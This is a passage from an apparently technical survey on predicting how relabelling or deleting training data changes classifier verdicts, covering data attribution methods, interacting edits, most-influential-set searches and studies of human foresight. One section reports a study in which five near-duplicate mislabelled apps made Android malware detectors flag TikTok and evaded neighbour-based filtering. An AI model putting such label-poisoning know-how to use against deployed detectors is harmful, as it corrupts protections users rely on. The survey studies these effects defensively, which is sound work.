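With the simplest training rule, each step moves the parameters by the learning rate $\eta$ times the slope of the loss on the batch. The contribution of instance $i$ at step $k$ is then

$$-\eta\,\nabla L_i(\theta_k)^{T} a_{k+1},$$

where $a_{k+1}$ is the response of the final output to a change in the parameters just after that step. An instance has a large influence if it pushed the parameters in a direction that still mattered when training ended. To predict the effect of removing a group of instances, the method subtracts the sum of their influences.

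Storage used to be the obstacle to differentiating through training. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) note in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* that doing this directly for even a toy run on handwritten digits would mean storing terabytes. Their algorithm, REPLAY, saves a few training states and recomputes the others when needed by rerunning parts of training. This works because training with fixed randomness always passes through the same states. For 1,000 steps split repeatedly into ten segments, REPLAY needs space for about 30 states and runs the training procedure about four times.

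Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing a random 1% of the training data. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the linear datamodeling score was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model they trained further on examples of instructions, the score was 0.97, and earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predicted losses were also close to the true values, while those of earlier methods were not of the right order of magnitude. The predictions became less accurate as more data was removed, up to 20%, because the linear approximation then has to extrapolate further from the original training set.

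One MAGIC prediction takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For CIFAR-10, a prediction took 15 minutes on one processor. It shows the operator how much every training instance influences one item. If a detector blocks an invoice program, MAGIC could rank all the training labels by their influence on that verdict with the computation of a few training runs, whereas testing the labels one at a time might take millions of runs. Retraining is better for finding which items one edit will affect, because a single run gives the new score of every item, while MAGIC would need a separate calculation for each.

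### Many items at once

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, September 2026) reduces the computation required. It arranges the influences in a table with one row per test item and one column per training instance. MAGIC fills in one row with each backward pass, or replay. A replay can also start from a weighted mixture of several test items, and it then returns the same mixture of their rows. If many rows resemble one another, a few well-chosen mixtures contain most of the table's information. After each replay, a further forward pass shows how much of the new measurement belongs to each test item.

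Chen and colleagues give two rules for choosing the mixtures. MAGE aims to reproduce the numbers in the table, which favours the items with the strongest responses. SPELL puts every item on an equal footing, because the linear datamodeling score does so too. The researchers tested both on 500 items at a time, with a photograph classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and a language model trained further on short children's stories (TinyStories). These are the linear datamodeling scores with 1% of the data removed:

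| Method | Replays | CIFAR-10 | TinyStories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mixtures | 50 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| MAGE | 50 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Random mixtures | 100 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| MAGE | 100 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |

SPELL is the best of the methods that need less computation, but with a fifth of the replays it reaches only about half of MAGIC's score. Better mixtures would not help much. Chen and colleagues calculated that mixtures chosen with full knowledge of the table would have scored 0.39 on CIFAR-10 with 50 replays and 0.52 with 100. The items' influences apparently differ too much for a small number of mixtures to capture them.

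MAGE looks much better by its own standard, overall error. With 100 replays on CIFAR-10, its error was 16% of the size of the table, while SPELL's was 78%. An operator who wants to compare items needs influences on the right scale, so MAGE may be more useful than SPELL despite its lower score. However, this error measures distance from MAGIC's estimates, not from retraining results, and it depends mostly on the strongest rows.

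### Training that responds smoothly

MAGIC's exact derivatives predict the effect of an edit well only if training is smooth in the instance weights, and standard training procedures often are not. When Engstrom and colleagues calculated derivatives for ordinary training runs, the results were often infinite.

One proposed check uses three training runs: one on the original data, one with a small random change to the data, and one with twice that change. For each parameter, it compares the direction of movement from the first run to the second with the direction from the second to the third. The result is an average over the parameters, with more weight on those that moved most. It is 1 if every parameter kept moving in the same direction and $-1$ if every parameter reversed. The original experiment changed the pixels of 1,000 training images, but an operator could apply the same check to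 instance weights.

Several adjustments made training smoother, including widening the network, shrinking its final output, and moving a step that rescales the signals between layers. The smoothest versions lost little accuracy. An operator may therefore be able to get predictable responses by changing how the network trains. This does not extend to boosted trees like those in Joyce and colleagues' malware detector, whose splits can still change abruptly when the training data are edited.

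### From a good ranking to a correct verdict

A method can have a high rank correlation and still predict verdicts incorrectly. Suppose a file's actual scores after four different edits are 0.44, 0.46, 0.48 and 0.51, and a method predicts 0.51, 0.53, 0.56 and 0.60. The predicted scores are in the right order, so the rank correlation is 1. But with a threshold of 0.5, the method predicts that the detector will block the file after every edit, when it actually does so only after the fourth. MAGIC's predictions were also close in absolute terms, which makes such errors less likely, but even a small error can give the wrong verdict if it exceeds the distance between the file's score and the threshold. If the operator resets the threshold after retraining, the method also has to accurately predict the scores of the benign files that determine the new threshold.

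The scores also come from random removals, whereas operators choose their edits. Removing 1% of CIFAR-10 takes out 500 images. These are mostly unrelated to one another, and the network probably classified most of them correctly. An operator typically relabels a few files that the classifier got wrong, often from the same family. It is unclear which effect is easier to predict. Changing a few labels alters the training set much less than 500 removals do, which favours a linear approximation. But a relabelling can have several times the effect of a removal, as Yang and colleagues' figures show, and edits to similar files push the model in the same direction.

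MAGIC could in principle predict the effect of relabelling an instance. The operator would add a copy of the instance with the new label to the training set at a weight of 0, which leaves the network unchanged, and calculate the influence of both versions. The prediction would be the new version's influence minus the old version's. The same method would work for new instances, as long as the operator already has them. Neither Ilyas and Engstrom nor Chen and colleagues report testing this. Any prediction would apply only to a network trained with the same random choices, so the operator would have to repeat the calculation for each additional seed.

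Recent experiments with wrong labels mostly test how well a method finds them, rather than how well it predicts the effect of an edit. *f-INE* mislabelled 20% of a set of handwritten digits and checked how many of those images ranked near the top by influence. Its method found about 4% more of them than ordinary influence functions did. In one test in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026), a cut-off on the influence score caught almost 90% of the flipped labels and only 0.4% of the correct ones. *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025) comes closer to relabelling. It gives each training image the label with the largest estimated benefit for a set of clean images, then counts how often that label is the true one.

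Such tools could help an operator decide which labels to review, but they do not show how the classifier will behave after the operator corrects those labels. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared the verdicts predicted for chosen relabellings with those of a retrained classifier. MAGIC, MAGE and SPELL were tested on photographs and ordinary text, so their accuracy is unknown on malware or network traffic, where attackers keep changing the items.

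## When several edits act together

The estimates described so far mostly concern one edit at a time, but operators usually collect corrections and retrain once on the whole batch. For a file whose score matters to the operator, write effect(a) for the response when the operator makes edit $a$ alone. The interaction of two edits is

$$\text{interaction}(a,b)=\text{effect}(a\text{ and }b)-\text{effect}(a)-\text{effect}(b).$$

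If no edits in a batch interact, the operator can predict the result by adding up the effects of each edit on its own. Relabellings in a least-squares model never interact in their effect on scores, as the two corrections to five files showed. For most other combinations of model and type of edit, the edits interact.

### Masking, reinforcement and cancellation

Here are three invented examples, each with two edits and their effects on one file's score:

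| Pattern | First edit alone | Second edit alone | Both edits | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | +0.11 | +0.11 | +1.20 | +0.98 |
| Reinforcement | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.74 | +0.70 |
| Cancellation | +0.72 | 0 | +0.02 | −0.70 |

In the masking example, a least-squares model has one weight and no intercept, so a file's score is the weight times its number of suspicious calls. The training set holds two malicious files with one call each, correctly labelled $+1$, and two copies of a malicious file with three calls, both wrongly labelled $-1$. The fitted weight is $-0.2$, so the classifier labels all four files benign. Deleting one of the mislabelled copies raises the weight only to $-0.09$, because the other copy keeps it negative. Deleting both raises the weight, and so the score of a file with one call, to 1. An operator who tested the deletions one at a time would conclude that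 neither mattered much.

The reinforcement example uses the decision tree that could split on either packing or the signature. Suppose that two of the 11 unsigned, unpacked files, rather than one, are wrongly labelled "benign". Correcting only one label leaves the tree splitting on packing and raises the score of these files from 0.12 to 0.14. Correcting both makes the signature the better split and raises the score to 0.86. It also lowers the score of the packed, signed files from 0.86 to 0.14, although neither correction alone affects them.

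One correct relabelling can cancel the effect of another. In the original tree, correcting one file's label was enough to change the split and raise that file's score from 0.14 to 0.86. If the operator's batch also corrects a packed, signed file from benign to malicious, packing again has the lower index, 0.240 against 0.255, so the tree keeps its old split and the first file's score rises only to 0.16.

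The size of an interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. In the earlier logistic regression example, one of 20 identical files is labelled malicious. Relabelling one more file as malicious raises the score by 0.75. Relabelling two more raises it by 1.21 instead of 1.49, the sum of their separate effects, so the interaction is $-0.28$. The same edits raise the predicted probability from 5% to 10% to 15%, so there is no interaction on the probability scale.

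### Adding up single influences

For a least-squares model with one weight $\beta$, there is an exact formula for deleting a set $S$ of training instances. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, write it as

$$\hat\beta-\hat\beta_{-S}=\frac{\sum_{i\in S}x_i r_i}{\sum_{i\notin S}x_i^2},$$

where $r_i$ is the residual of instance $i$. The numerator is a plain sum over the deleted instances. The denominator covers only the instances that remain, so each deletion also weakens the resistance to the others. An influence function keeps the full denominator. In the masking example it predicts that deleting both copies will raise the weight by 0.12, a tenth of the true change.

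The error depends on leverage. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, show that deleting all $c$ copies of an instance with leverage $h$ has

$$\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times the effect of deleting one. The two copies in the example have a leverage of 0.45 each, which makes the ratio 11. For two copies with a leverage of 0.01 it is 2.02, and adding up the single effects would be nearly right.

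On real data, sums of influences rank groups of instances well but often get the size of the effect wrong. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) trained logistic regressions on five datasets, including 4,137 emails labelled as spam or legitimate. For each dataset they formed 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training instances (about 10 to 1,030 emails). They built most groups from similar instances to make the estimates as inaccurate as possible, then retrained without each group in turn.

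The rank correlation between summed influence and actual effect was between 0.89 and 0.99. The sums usually underestimated the effect of deleting a group, sometimes badly, and for the same reason they tend to overestimate the effect of adding one. Koh and colleagues could not explain why the correlation was so high. They also constructed artificial cases in which the sum had the opposite sign to a more accurate estimate of the effect, so a high correlation is not guaranteed on other datasets.

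Recalculating the curvature of the loss without the deleted group removed most of the error. This requires a new matrix calculation for each group, so it is impractical for searching through millions of groups. An operator checking a single batch for a linear detector could easily do it.

Another remedy adds a correction for every pair of instances in the group. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) derives a version for logistic regression in which the sign of the correction depends on the labels. Adding two similar instances with the same label helps less than the sum of their separate effects, because their evidence overlaps, while adding two with opposite labels helps more, because the pair helps locate the boundary. The corrected estimates matched the results of retraining more closely than plain sums did on all six combinations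 of dataset and model tested, some of which used neural networks.

The correction comes from the curvature of the quantity the operator wants to predict, such as the loss on a file. A linear classifier's score has no curvature, so its correction is zero and the estimate is still a plain sum.

### Searching for the most influential set

An operator might also ask about the worst case, or which small set of instances would change a result the most if deleted. Much of the work on this comes from economics, where a few data points can decide a study's conclusion. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, cite a trial of small loans with more than 16,500 households. Dropping 15 of them produces a statistically significant result of the opposite sign. Checking every set of 16 households, at one second per set, would take over $10^{46}$ years.

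The fastest shortcut is to rank the instances by their individual influence and delete the highest-ranked, but masking can make this fail. In a gene-expression dataset with 65,539 data points, deleting 172 of them reverses the sign of the relation between two genes. Huang and colleagues used ranking methods to choose 656 points to delete, and the sign stayed the same. In a dataset of 340 house sales, deleting three reverses the estimated effect of pool size on price, but the ranking methods also failed to identify those three.

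A slower procedure deletes one instance, refits the model, ranks the remaining instances again and repeats. It found both sets and was the only method to pass every test. On 75,000 simulated instances with 50 features it took 76 seconds, compared with 0.03 seconds for the fastest ranking. Hu and colleagues found that refitting also improved the search in logistic regression and in a small neural network.

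Both procedures are greedy, meaning that they take the instance that looks best without considering which later choices it rules out. Refitting cannot repair a bad first choice. Konrad and Kuschnig illustrate this by fitting a line to five points and looking for the three whose deletion changes the slope most. The greedy procedure first deletes the point with the largest individual influence and never puts it back, but that point is not in the best set. The best set is the three leftmost points, and deleting them makes the line flat.

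Their own algorithm always finds the best set of $k$ instances for a single weight:

1. Start with a guess $\eta$ for the largest achievable change.
2. Give each instance the value $x_i r_i+\eta x_i^2$, which counts both its own pull and the resistance that would disappear with it.
3. Select the $k$ instances with the highest values and calculate the exact change from deleting them. Use this as the new $\eta$.
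4. Repeat until the selected set stays the same.

Each round takes time proportional to the number of instances, whereas trying every set of 10 out of 100 would take about 200 days at a million sets per second. The method does not directly apply to a classifier, because it holds the adjustments for all other features fixed and a classification depends on many weights at once.

The size of the critical set varies greatly, even within one study. In *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024) calculated guaranteed minimum sizes, a type of limit covered in a later section. In data from a cash-transfer programme, deleting five of 4,543 observations reverses one result. Another result from the same programme survives the deletion of any 177 of its 10,368 observations.

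### How many labels it takes to change a verdict

Yang and colleagues searched for small sets of instances to relabel rather than delete. Their program, described in the previous section, ranks instances by their individual effects on an item's predicted probability and adds up the largest. Adding up effects on the probability instead of the score is sensible. For the 20 identical files, it correctly predicts that nine relabellings will bring the probability to 50%, while the influence formula for scores predicts that three will be enough.

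On average, the sets made up only 0.3% of the training data for loan records, 0.5% for hate-speech posts and 2% for film reviews. According to the paper's abstract, relabelling fewer than 2% of the training points can "always" flip a prediction, but the paper's results are weaker. If we count the items for which the program found no set, retraining flipped only 49% of the loan verdicts and about 40% of the essay verdicts.

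The remaining verdicts may not be safe. The program ignores interactions between edits, so it can miss a set that would flip the verdict, and even where the flip succeeded, a smaller set may exist.

A model's confidence did not reliably indicate how easily relabelling could overturn its verdict. On the hate-speech data, relabelling a few posts could overturn some verdicts in which the model was highly confident, although on other datasets confidence was closely related to the number of labels that had to change. The 20 identical files show how verdicts with the same probability can require different numbers of changes. With one malicious label among them, they have a 5% probability of malice, as would 2,000 identical files with 100 such labels. To change the verdict, the operator would have to relabel 10 files in the small group and 901 in the large one.

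A model can also become more fragile with little loss of accuracy. When Yang and colleagues deliberately mislabelled up to 30% of a training set, the model's accuracy barely fell, but it took noticeably fewer relabellings to change a prediction.

### Five wrong labels in an Android detector

Developers of Android malware detectors often take their training labels from antivirus products. In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) studied how much damage a few wrong labels from that source could do. They used about 40,000 apps, half of them malicious, and trained each detector on 80% of the apps in each of ten random splits. Each training set also contained added instances that closely resembled one harmless app, TikTok, but were labelled "malware". They then checked how the detector classified the unaltered app.

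No detector flagged TikTok without the added instances. With five of them, or 0.015% of the training data, the share of runs in which the detector called TikTok malware was as follows:

| Detector | At a false positive rate of 1% | At a false positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 100% | 0% |
| Boosted trees | 100% | 0% |
| Neural network | 80% | 60% |
| Random forest, features from sequences of function calls | 100% | 90% |
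| Random forest, features from the call graph | 100% | 80% |

The threshold made a large difference. At the stricter rate, the support vector machine never flagged TikTok, even with 1,000 added instances, while the boosted trees flagged it in half of the runs with 50 and in all of the runs with 500.

A handful of errors concentrated around one app reversed its verdict, but an operator who watched only the overall detection rate would have missed this. At a false positive rate of 1%, five added instances changed the detection rate by less than one percentage point in every detector. Many scattered errors did little damage. When Lan and colleagues labelled 328 randomly chosen benign apps as "malware" in a separate experiment, detection fell by at most two points.

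The study tested only one target app, and the researchers designed the added instances to resemble it. They did not try adding a single instance, so the results don't show how much of the effect came from the instances acting together. An operator's ordinary mistakes would rarely all involve apps so similar to one target, though they could if an antivirus product mislabelled several versions of the same app.

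Near-duplicates with the same wrong label are also hard to filter out. The researchers tried discarding training instances whose labels disagreed with those of their nearest neighbours. With 100 added instances and a false positive rate of 1%, every type of detector still flagged TikTok in at least nine runs out of ten. The mislabelled instances were one another's neighbours, so their labels agreed.

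### Why operators cannot see the dangerous sets

Methods that predict the effect of a typical batch can still miss sets like these. A random deletion of 1% of the training data, as in the tests of MAGIC, has about a one-in-a-million chance of including all three instances in a given set. A high linear datamodeling score is therefore almost no evidence about rare but powerful combinations. Hu and colleagues also object that the score is based on the assumption that influences add up, and may favour methods that share it.

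Plotting the data helps in simple cases. Huang and colleagues recommend it because the influential points in their examples lay far from the rest and would have stood out, but a plot is little help with thousands of features. Influential sets also differ from one verdict to another, so an operator can't draw up a single list of dangerous labels. Every training set has a most influential subset, so finding it doesn't show that it is unusual. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) offers a statistical test for whether the subset's influence is larger than chance would produce.

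Interactions also make it harder to trace a fault after retraining. Suppose a batch of 80 edits causes a false alarm. If one edit is responsible and training is repeatable, the operator can find it in about seven retrainings by repeatedly halving the batch. If the false alarm requires two edits and halving separates them, neither half reproduces it. If either of two near-duplicate edits is enough to cause it, leaving out just one changes nothing, so both look harmless. Leaving out all similar edits together would expose the near-duplicates, but the operator would then have to work out which of the discarded labels were worth keeping.

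## How well people foresee the effect of the labels they give

An analyst deciding whether to relabel a file usually has no software estimate of the effect and must rely on judgement. Many experiments have studied people who teach or correct a learning program, but few tested whether those people could predict what the program would do after retraining. Most recorded how much control people felt they had, or whether their corrections made the program more accurate. Neither shows foresight, because operators can improve a detector without knowing which verdicts will change, and can feel in control even when their corrections have no effect.

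### Forecasts of a corrected classifier

*No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) came closest to a forecasting test. It reports two online experiments, each with 180 participants, few of whom knew much about machine learning. Participants reviewed 20 emails that a naive Bayes classifier had labelled "hockey" or "baseball". Naive Bayes counts how often each word occurs in each class of training email, then treats every word in a new email as separate evidence. In the first experiment, the classifier had trained on only 16 emails and was 76.5% accurate.

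A third of the participants gave the classifier the correct label of each email, a third told it which three words should matter, and a third gave no feedback. Half of each group also saw the three words that had most influenced each verdict. The researchers told everyone who gave feedback that the classifier would learn from it after the 20th email. Participants then predicted how the classifier would label four emails, two from the original 20 and two similar ones.

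One of the four was an email that the classifier had already got wrong. Of the participants who had given feedback, 82% predicted that it would now get this email right, compared with 53% of those who had given none. In the whole experiment, participants predicted only four times that the classifier would mislabel an email after correctly labelling that email or a similar one.

In effect, most participants who gave feedback predicted that their corrections would work and that nothing else would get worse. The researchers did not compare these predictions with an updated classifier, so it is unknown how accurate they were. When the researchers later applied the feedback, classification accuracy rose to an average of 83.6% with the corrected labels and 86.2% with the suggested words. The corrected labels reduced the errors on 796 test emails from about 187 to about 131, but this net figure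 doesn't show how many emails were classified correctly before the update and incorrectly after it.

Optimism was fairly reasonable in this setting because twenty new labels more than doubled the training set. Each label therefore had far more influence than it would in a detector trained on millions of files. Participants' reasons were less reassuring. A fifth explained their expectations by saying that the model teaches itself, and only 13% of those who had given no feedback pointed out that the model had nothing to learn from. In the second experiment, which used a classifier with 94.4% accuracy, one participant wrote that such programs "just get better at what they do the more they do them".

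### Understanding the current classifier

If people forecast badly because they don't know how the classifier works, explanations should help. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues tested EluciDebug, a program that explains a naive Bayes email sorter to its user, in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015). They gave 77 people with little or no programming experience 30 minutes to improve a sorter initially trained on five hockey and five baseball messages. The 37 people in the control group could only label messages. The other 40 could also see which words the sorter used, how much each word counted and how the size of each folder affected its predictions, and they could change the words and their weights.

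Everyone then took a written test about a similar sorter that had learned from three messages on swimming and tennis. They had to state which topic it would assign to each of 12 new messages, and why. Kulesza and colleagues graded only the reasons, because some people might have guessed the topics. These are the average scores:

| What the correct reason involved | Maximum | Labels only | With EluciDebug |
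|---|---|---|---|
| Words obviously related to the topic | 8 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| Words with no obvious relation to it | 8 | 2.8 | 6.8 |
| The number of messages in each folder | 8 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Total | 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |

EluciDebug's users understood the sorter much better than the other group did, mainly because they knew about the words it used that an outsider would not guess. Most people in both groups failed every question about folder sizes. This matters for predicting the effect of a label, because labels affect unrelated messages partly by changing folder sizes.

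Suppose a sorter of this kind uses ten words, which occur 20 times in total in the hockey folder, and five of those occurrences are "goalie". The sorter adds one to each word's count to avoid zeros, so it estimates the share of "goalie" as $(5+1)/(20+10)$, or 20%. The user now correctly files a sixth hockey message, which contains the other nine words ten times in total but never "goalie". The share falls to $6/40$, or 15%. The folder's growth from five messages to six also multiplies every message's odds of being about hockey by $6/5$. For a hockey message whose only known word is "goalie", the two changes together multiply the odds by $0.75 \times 1.2 = 0.9$, so the correct label has made the sorter slightly less likely to recognise that message as hockey.

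A display of the current feature weights would show a user that "goalie" was strong evidence for hockey, but the user would still have to infer how retraining with the next label would change the model. A list of influential words would also have missed the mislabelled item in the earlier hate-speech example, because that item shared no words with the sentence it affected.

Labels are also ambiguous because they don't specify which feature the program should learn from. Kulesza and colleagues imagine an engineer, Alice, who files her colleague Bob's email about hockey in a sports folder. She has to hope that the program will learn from the topic rather than the sender. If she raises the weight of "hockey" herself, she at least knows which feature will count for more.

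Better understanding did not always produce a better classifier. EluciDebug's users, who chose the words their classifiers used, got an average F1 of 0.85, against 0.77 for the control group, whose classifiers used ten words chosen by the program. When the researchers retrained the classifiers on every word in the labelled messages, the control group scored 0.94 and EluciDebug's users 0.87. The control group had therefore supplied the better training set, although it understood its classifiers less well. Its members had labelled 182 messages on average, against 47 for EluciDebug's users. Across all participants, the correlation between understanding and accuracy was only 0.28.

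Evidence on other kinds of explanation is mixed even when the model stays fixed. Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues report that earlier researchers found explanations helped people predict the behaviour of a model of apartment prices but not of a program that answered questions about pictures. They suggest that people may have expected the picture program to change. In their own experiments, highlighting the influential words did not significantly change how much improvement people expected.

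Neural networks seem to be no easier to predict for the people who train them. Sanchez, Caramiaux and colleagues (2021), in *How do People Train a Machine?*, asked 12 participants to think aloud while teaching a network to recognise sketches. Simple operations on the drawings helped them understand the network, but some of its inherent properties confused them. The order of the sketches also mattered, particularly early on, which someone who thinks only about whether each label is correct could easily miss. In *Deep Learning Uncertainty in Machine Teaching*, non-experts trained a classifier on pictures of cards and then tried to predict its outputs. Participants who used a display of the model's uncertainty to choose training pictures did not train it significantly better and were no better at predicting its outputs.

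Another option is to show people the effect of an action instead of how the model works. In *The Impact of More Transparent Interfaces on Behavior in Personalized Recommendation* (2020), Schnabel, Amershi and colleagues let people preview how their feedback would change a list of recommendations. People preferred this design, rated it as more transparent and became more selective about which items they liked. The preview evidently influenced their feedback, but it also removed the need to forecast, so the result doesn't show whether they learned to predict effects themselves.

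### Feeling in control

Research on topic models offers a way to separate an edit that fails from an edit that has side effects. A topic model sorts documents into themes without labels and represents each theme by a ranked list of words. Users correct it by adding or removing words, merging topics and so on. Kumar, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2019), in *Why Didn't You Listen to Me?*, measured control over a word's position as

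$$\text{control} = \frac{\text{actual change in rank}}{\text{expected change in rank}}.$$

A control score of 1 means the edit did what the user asked, and a negative score means it did the opposite. In one example, a user wants to add "injustice" to a topic about law, where it ranks 1,035th. One system moves it to first place, but another moves it only to 631st because the word is too rare in the documents to rise further. If the user expected first place, the second system's control score is $404/1034$, or 0.39. Systems with higher control scores generally produced less coherent topics.

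Kumar and colleagues tested their systems with simulated users, so their scores don't measure what people notice. In *Digging into User Control*, Smith-Renner, Kumar and colleagues (2020) gave the same three designs to 100 people recruited online and analysed the results of 95. Each person spent about half an hour organising some 9,000 complaints about airlines into topics, making 31 changes on average. The researchers measured whether the system carried out each edit, which they called adherence, and how many of the top 20 words changed in topics the user had not edited. Participants rated both on a scale from 1 to 7.

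| System | Measured adherence (maximum 1) | Perceived adherence | Words replaced in other topics | Perceived unexpected changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable priors, random sampling | 0.84 | 5.5 | 12% | 3.5 |
| Constraints, random sampling | 0.70 | 4.6 | 12% | 3.8 |
| Adjustable priors, variational inference | 0.82 | 5.7 | 3% | 2.6 |

Participants noticed when a system failed to carry out their edits, but they were much less consistent in noticing side effects on other topics. One system replaced only a quarter as many words in other topics as the others did, yet the difference in ratings was not statistically significant. The average ratings did differ in the expected direction, so a larger study might have found a difference. Some participants who noticed side effects liked them, because new words in a topic could be interesting. Side effects would presumably be less welcome to an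 operator whose detector started blocking invoices.

Users overlooked even failed edits when the results were hard to check. When they created a topic from a list of words, the system with constraints included only about half of the words, while the other two systems included them all. Users still rated all three about equally on this task. Minutes after finishing, the typical participant was wrong about two of the nine kinds of edit when recalling which ones they had used. Operators who rely on memory to connect a new false alarm with last week's labels may do no better.

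More than nine in ten participants thought they had improved their topics, but a standard measure of coherence rose for only 42% of them. The researchers suspect that the measure misses things users care about, so some participants whose scores did not rise may still have improved their topics. Such a gap would be easier to interpret with a malware detector, because most of its verdicts eventually prove correct or incorrect.

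People can also perceive a change in a classifier that has not changed. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, showed 107 people the output of a simulated face detector in three rounds of 30 photographs. Some participants only marked each result right or wrong, while others also corrected the boxes around the faces. The researchers told half of the participants that the detector was learning from their feedback between rounds, but it did not learn, and its accuracy was 80% in every round.

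The people who believed they were teaching the detector rated the statement "The system correctly uses my feedback" 4.71 out of 7 on average. Across all groups, participants thought the detector became less accurate from the first round to the third. In two further experiments, with a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science, participants thought accuracy had risen, although again it had not.

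How giving feedback affects trust is less clear. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020), people who corrected the face detector trusted it less and thought it less accurate, whether or not it improved. The 2026 experiment reused part of those data and added new groups. People who corrected the boxes still had a more negative view of how the detector was changing, but the differences in trust and estimated accuracy were no longer significant. In the hockey and baseball experiments, giving feedback increased trust in the weaker classifier. Trust therefore seems to depend on the task and on how bad the program looks, and measuring it is a poor substitute for testing whether people can foresee the effect of their labels.

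### Security experts

Almost all of these participants were novices working on familiar subjects. Malware analysts know which files share code and which tricks attackers use, so they may be better at guessing which files a label will affect. But Beaugnon (2018) warns in *Expert-in-the-Loop Supervised Learning for Computer Security Detection Systems* that security experts may know little about machine learning.

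Beaugnon's thesis presents ILAB, a system that chooses items for a security expert to label and then updates a detection model. The user experiments involved a real labelling project, and the acknowledgements thank four participants. Beaugnon concludes that experts can build a labelled dataset with a low workload using ILAB. This is useful because experts care more about the total time they spend than about the number of labels, but it does not show whether they can foresee how their labels will change the model.

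The thesis also argues for something close to responsiveness, because detection methods "should not make mistakes on known examples". It divides the work between staff who examine alerts and staff who maintain the detectors. In such a team, the person who finds a wrong verdict may never see what retraining does, and so may have little chance to learn from it.

*Contrastive Adversarial Agents for Intentional Drift Induction in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Rivas and Piplai, 2026) describes a workflow in which analysts sort through alerts, review uncertain network traffic and label a limited number of examples, and these labels trigger updates to the detector. In the experiments, however, software plays both the attackers and the defender. None of the results described here shows how well security operators can predict a detector's response to relabelling.

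### How to test operators' forecasts

An experiment could measure this directly with a working detector and analysts who already review its alerts:

1. Pick about 20 real corrections, including some that fail to change the verdict on the edited file.
2. For each correction, list 20 other files along with the edited one. Some should come from the same family, some should be benign files with similar features, some should have scores near the threshold, and the rest should be random.
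3. Retrain the detector ten times without the correction, using different seeds, and show the analysts how often it calls each file malicious.
4. Ask the analysts for the probability that the detector will call each file malicious after the correction.
5. Retrain ten times with the correction, and score each forecast by its squared distance from the share of runs in which the detector calls the file malicious.

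Repeated runs keep run-to-run variation from being mistaken for an effect of the label. If training is deterministic, one run of each kind is enough.

One baseline is a forecast that nothing changes. Suppose the detector classifies a file as malicious in one run out of ten without the correction and in seven out of ten with it. The baseline's squared error is $(0.7-0.1)^2 = 0.36$, while an analyst who forecast 60% has an error of 0.01. A stricter baseline assumes that the edited file gets its new label and nothing else changes, which is close to what the hockey and baseball participants forecast. An analyst who can't beat that baseline hasn't shown any ability to predict how the correction affects other files.

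Counting correct forecasts would be misleading because most verdicts stay the same. If 30 out of 1,000 verdicts change, a forecast of no change is right 97% of the time. An analyst who spots 20 of the 30 but also predicts 40 changes that don't happen is right only 95% of the time. The researchers could add a more practical task, in which analysts choose 20 of the 1,000 files to check after retraining. Random choices would find 0.6 changed verdicts on average. A program that picked the files most similar to the edited one would be a harder baseline to beat.

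To find out whether explanations help, the researchers could show one group of analysts only the verdicts, a second group the detector's current feature weights as well, and a third group a software estimate of how the detector will respond. They should also ask each analyst how much control they felt and measure the retrained detector's accuracy, so that they can compare both with how well the same analysts predicted the response.

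Analysts would probably predict the effect most accurately for files from the same family as the edited one, where their knowledge of malware is most relevant, and least accurately for benign files that happen to share features with the malware, for example because both were packed with the same tool. A wrong forecast for those benign files is also the most likely to mean an unexpected false alarm.

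## Trial retraining and guaranteed limits on change

An operator who can't predict how a model will respond to a correction can still measure the response before it affects anyone. The operator trains a second model on the edited training set, runs both models on the same items, and reviews the verdicts that differ before deciding whether to deploy the new model. This trial covers only the items the operator thought to include. Mathematical limits on change can also cover untried edits, but they have drawbacks of their own.

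### Comparing old and new verdicts

A trial retraining could go as follows:

1. Train the new model with the same procedure as the deployed one, and choose its threshold by the usual rule.
2. Run both models on the edited instances, a large sample of recent items, and a list of items whose verdicts matter most, such as programs that every employee uses and malware that the operator has already dealt with.
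3. List the items on which the two models disagree, and review as many as time allows.
4. Deploy the new model, or change the edits and try again.

If training involves random choices, the operator should also retrain without the edits, to see how many verdicts change anyway.

The simplest measure is the share of verdicts that changed, which requires no labels. If there are only two possible labels, exactly one of the old and new models is wrong whenever they disagree, so reviewing any changed verdict uncovers an error. This measure does not reveal items that both models misjudge.

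With labels, the operator can also count the items that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Researchers call these negative flips, and the negative flip rate is their share of all $N$ items in the comparison:

$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{i : f_{\text{old}}(x_i)=y_i \text{ and } f_{\text{new}}(x_i)\neq y_i\}.$$

The positive flip rate is the share of items that went from wrong to right, and the change in accuracy is this rate minus the negative flip rate. A net gain of 50 correct verdicts out of 10,000 could come from 50 corrections and no new errors, or from 250 corrections and 200 new errors.

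### Detections lost in updates

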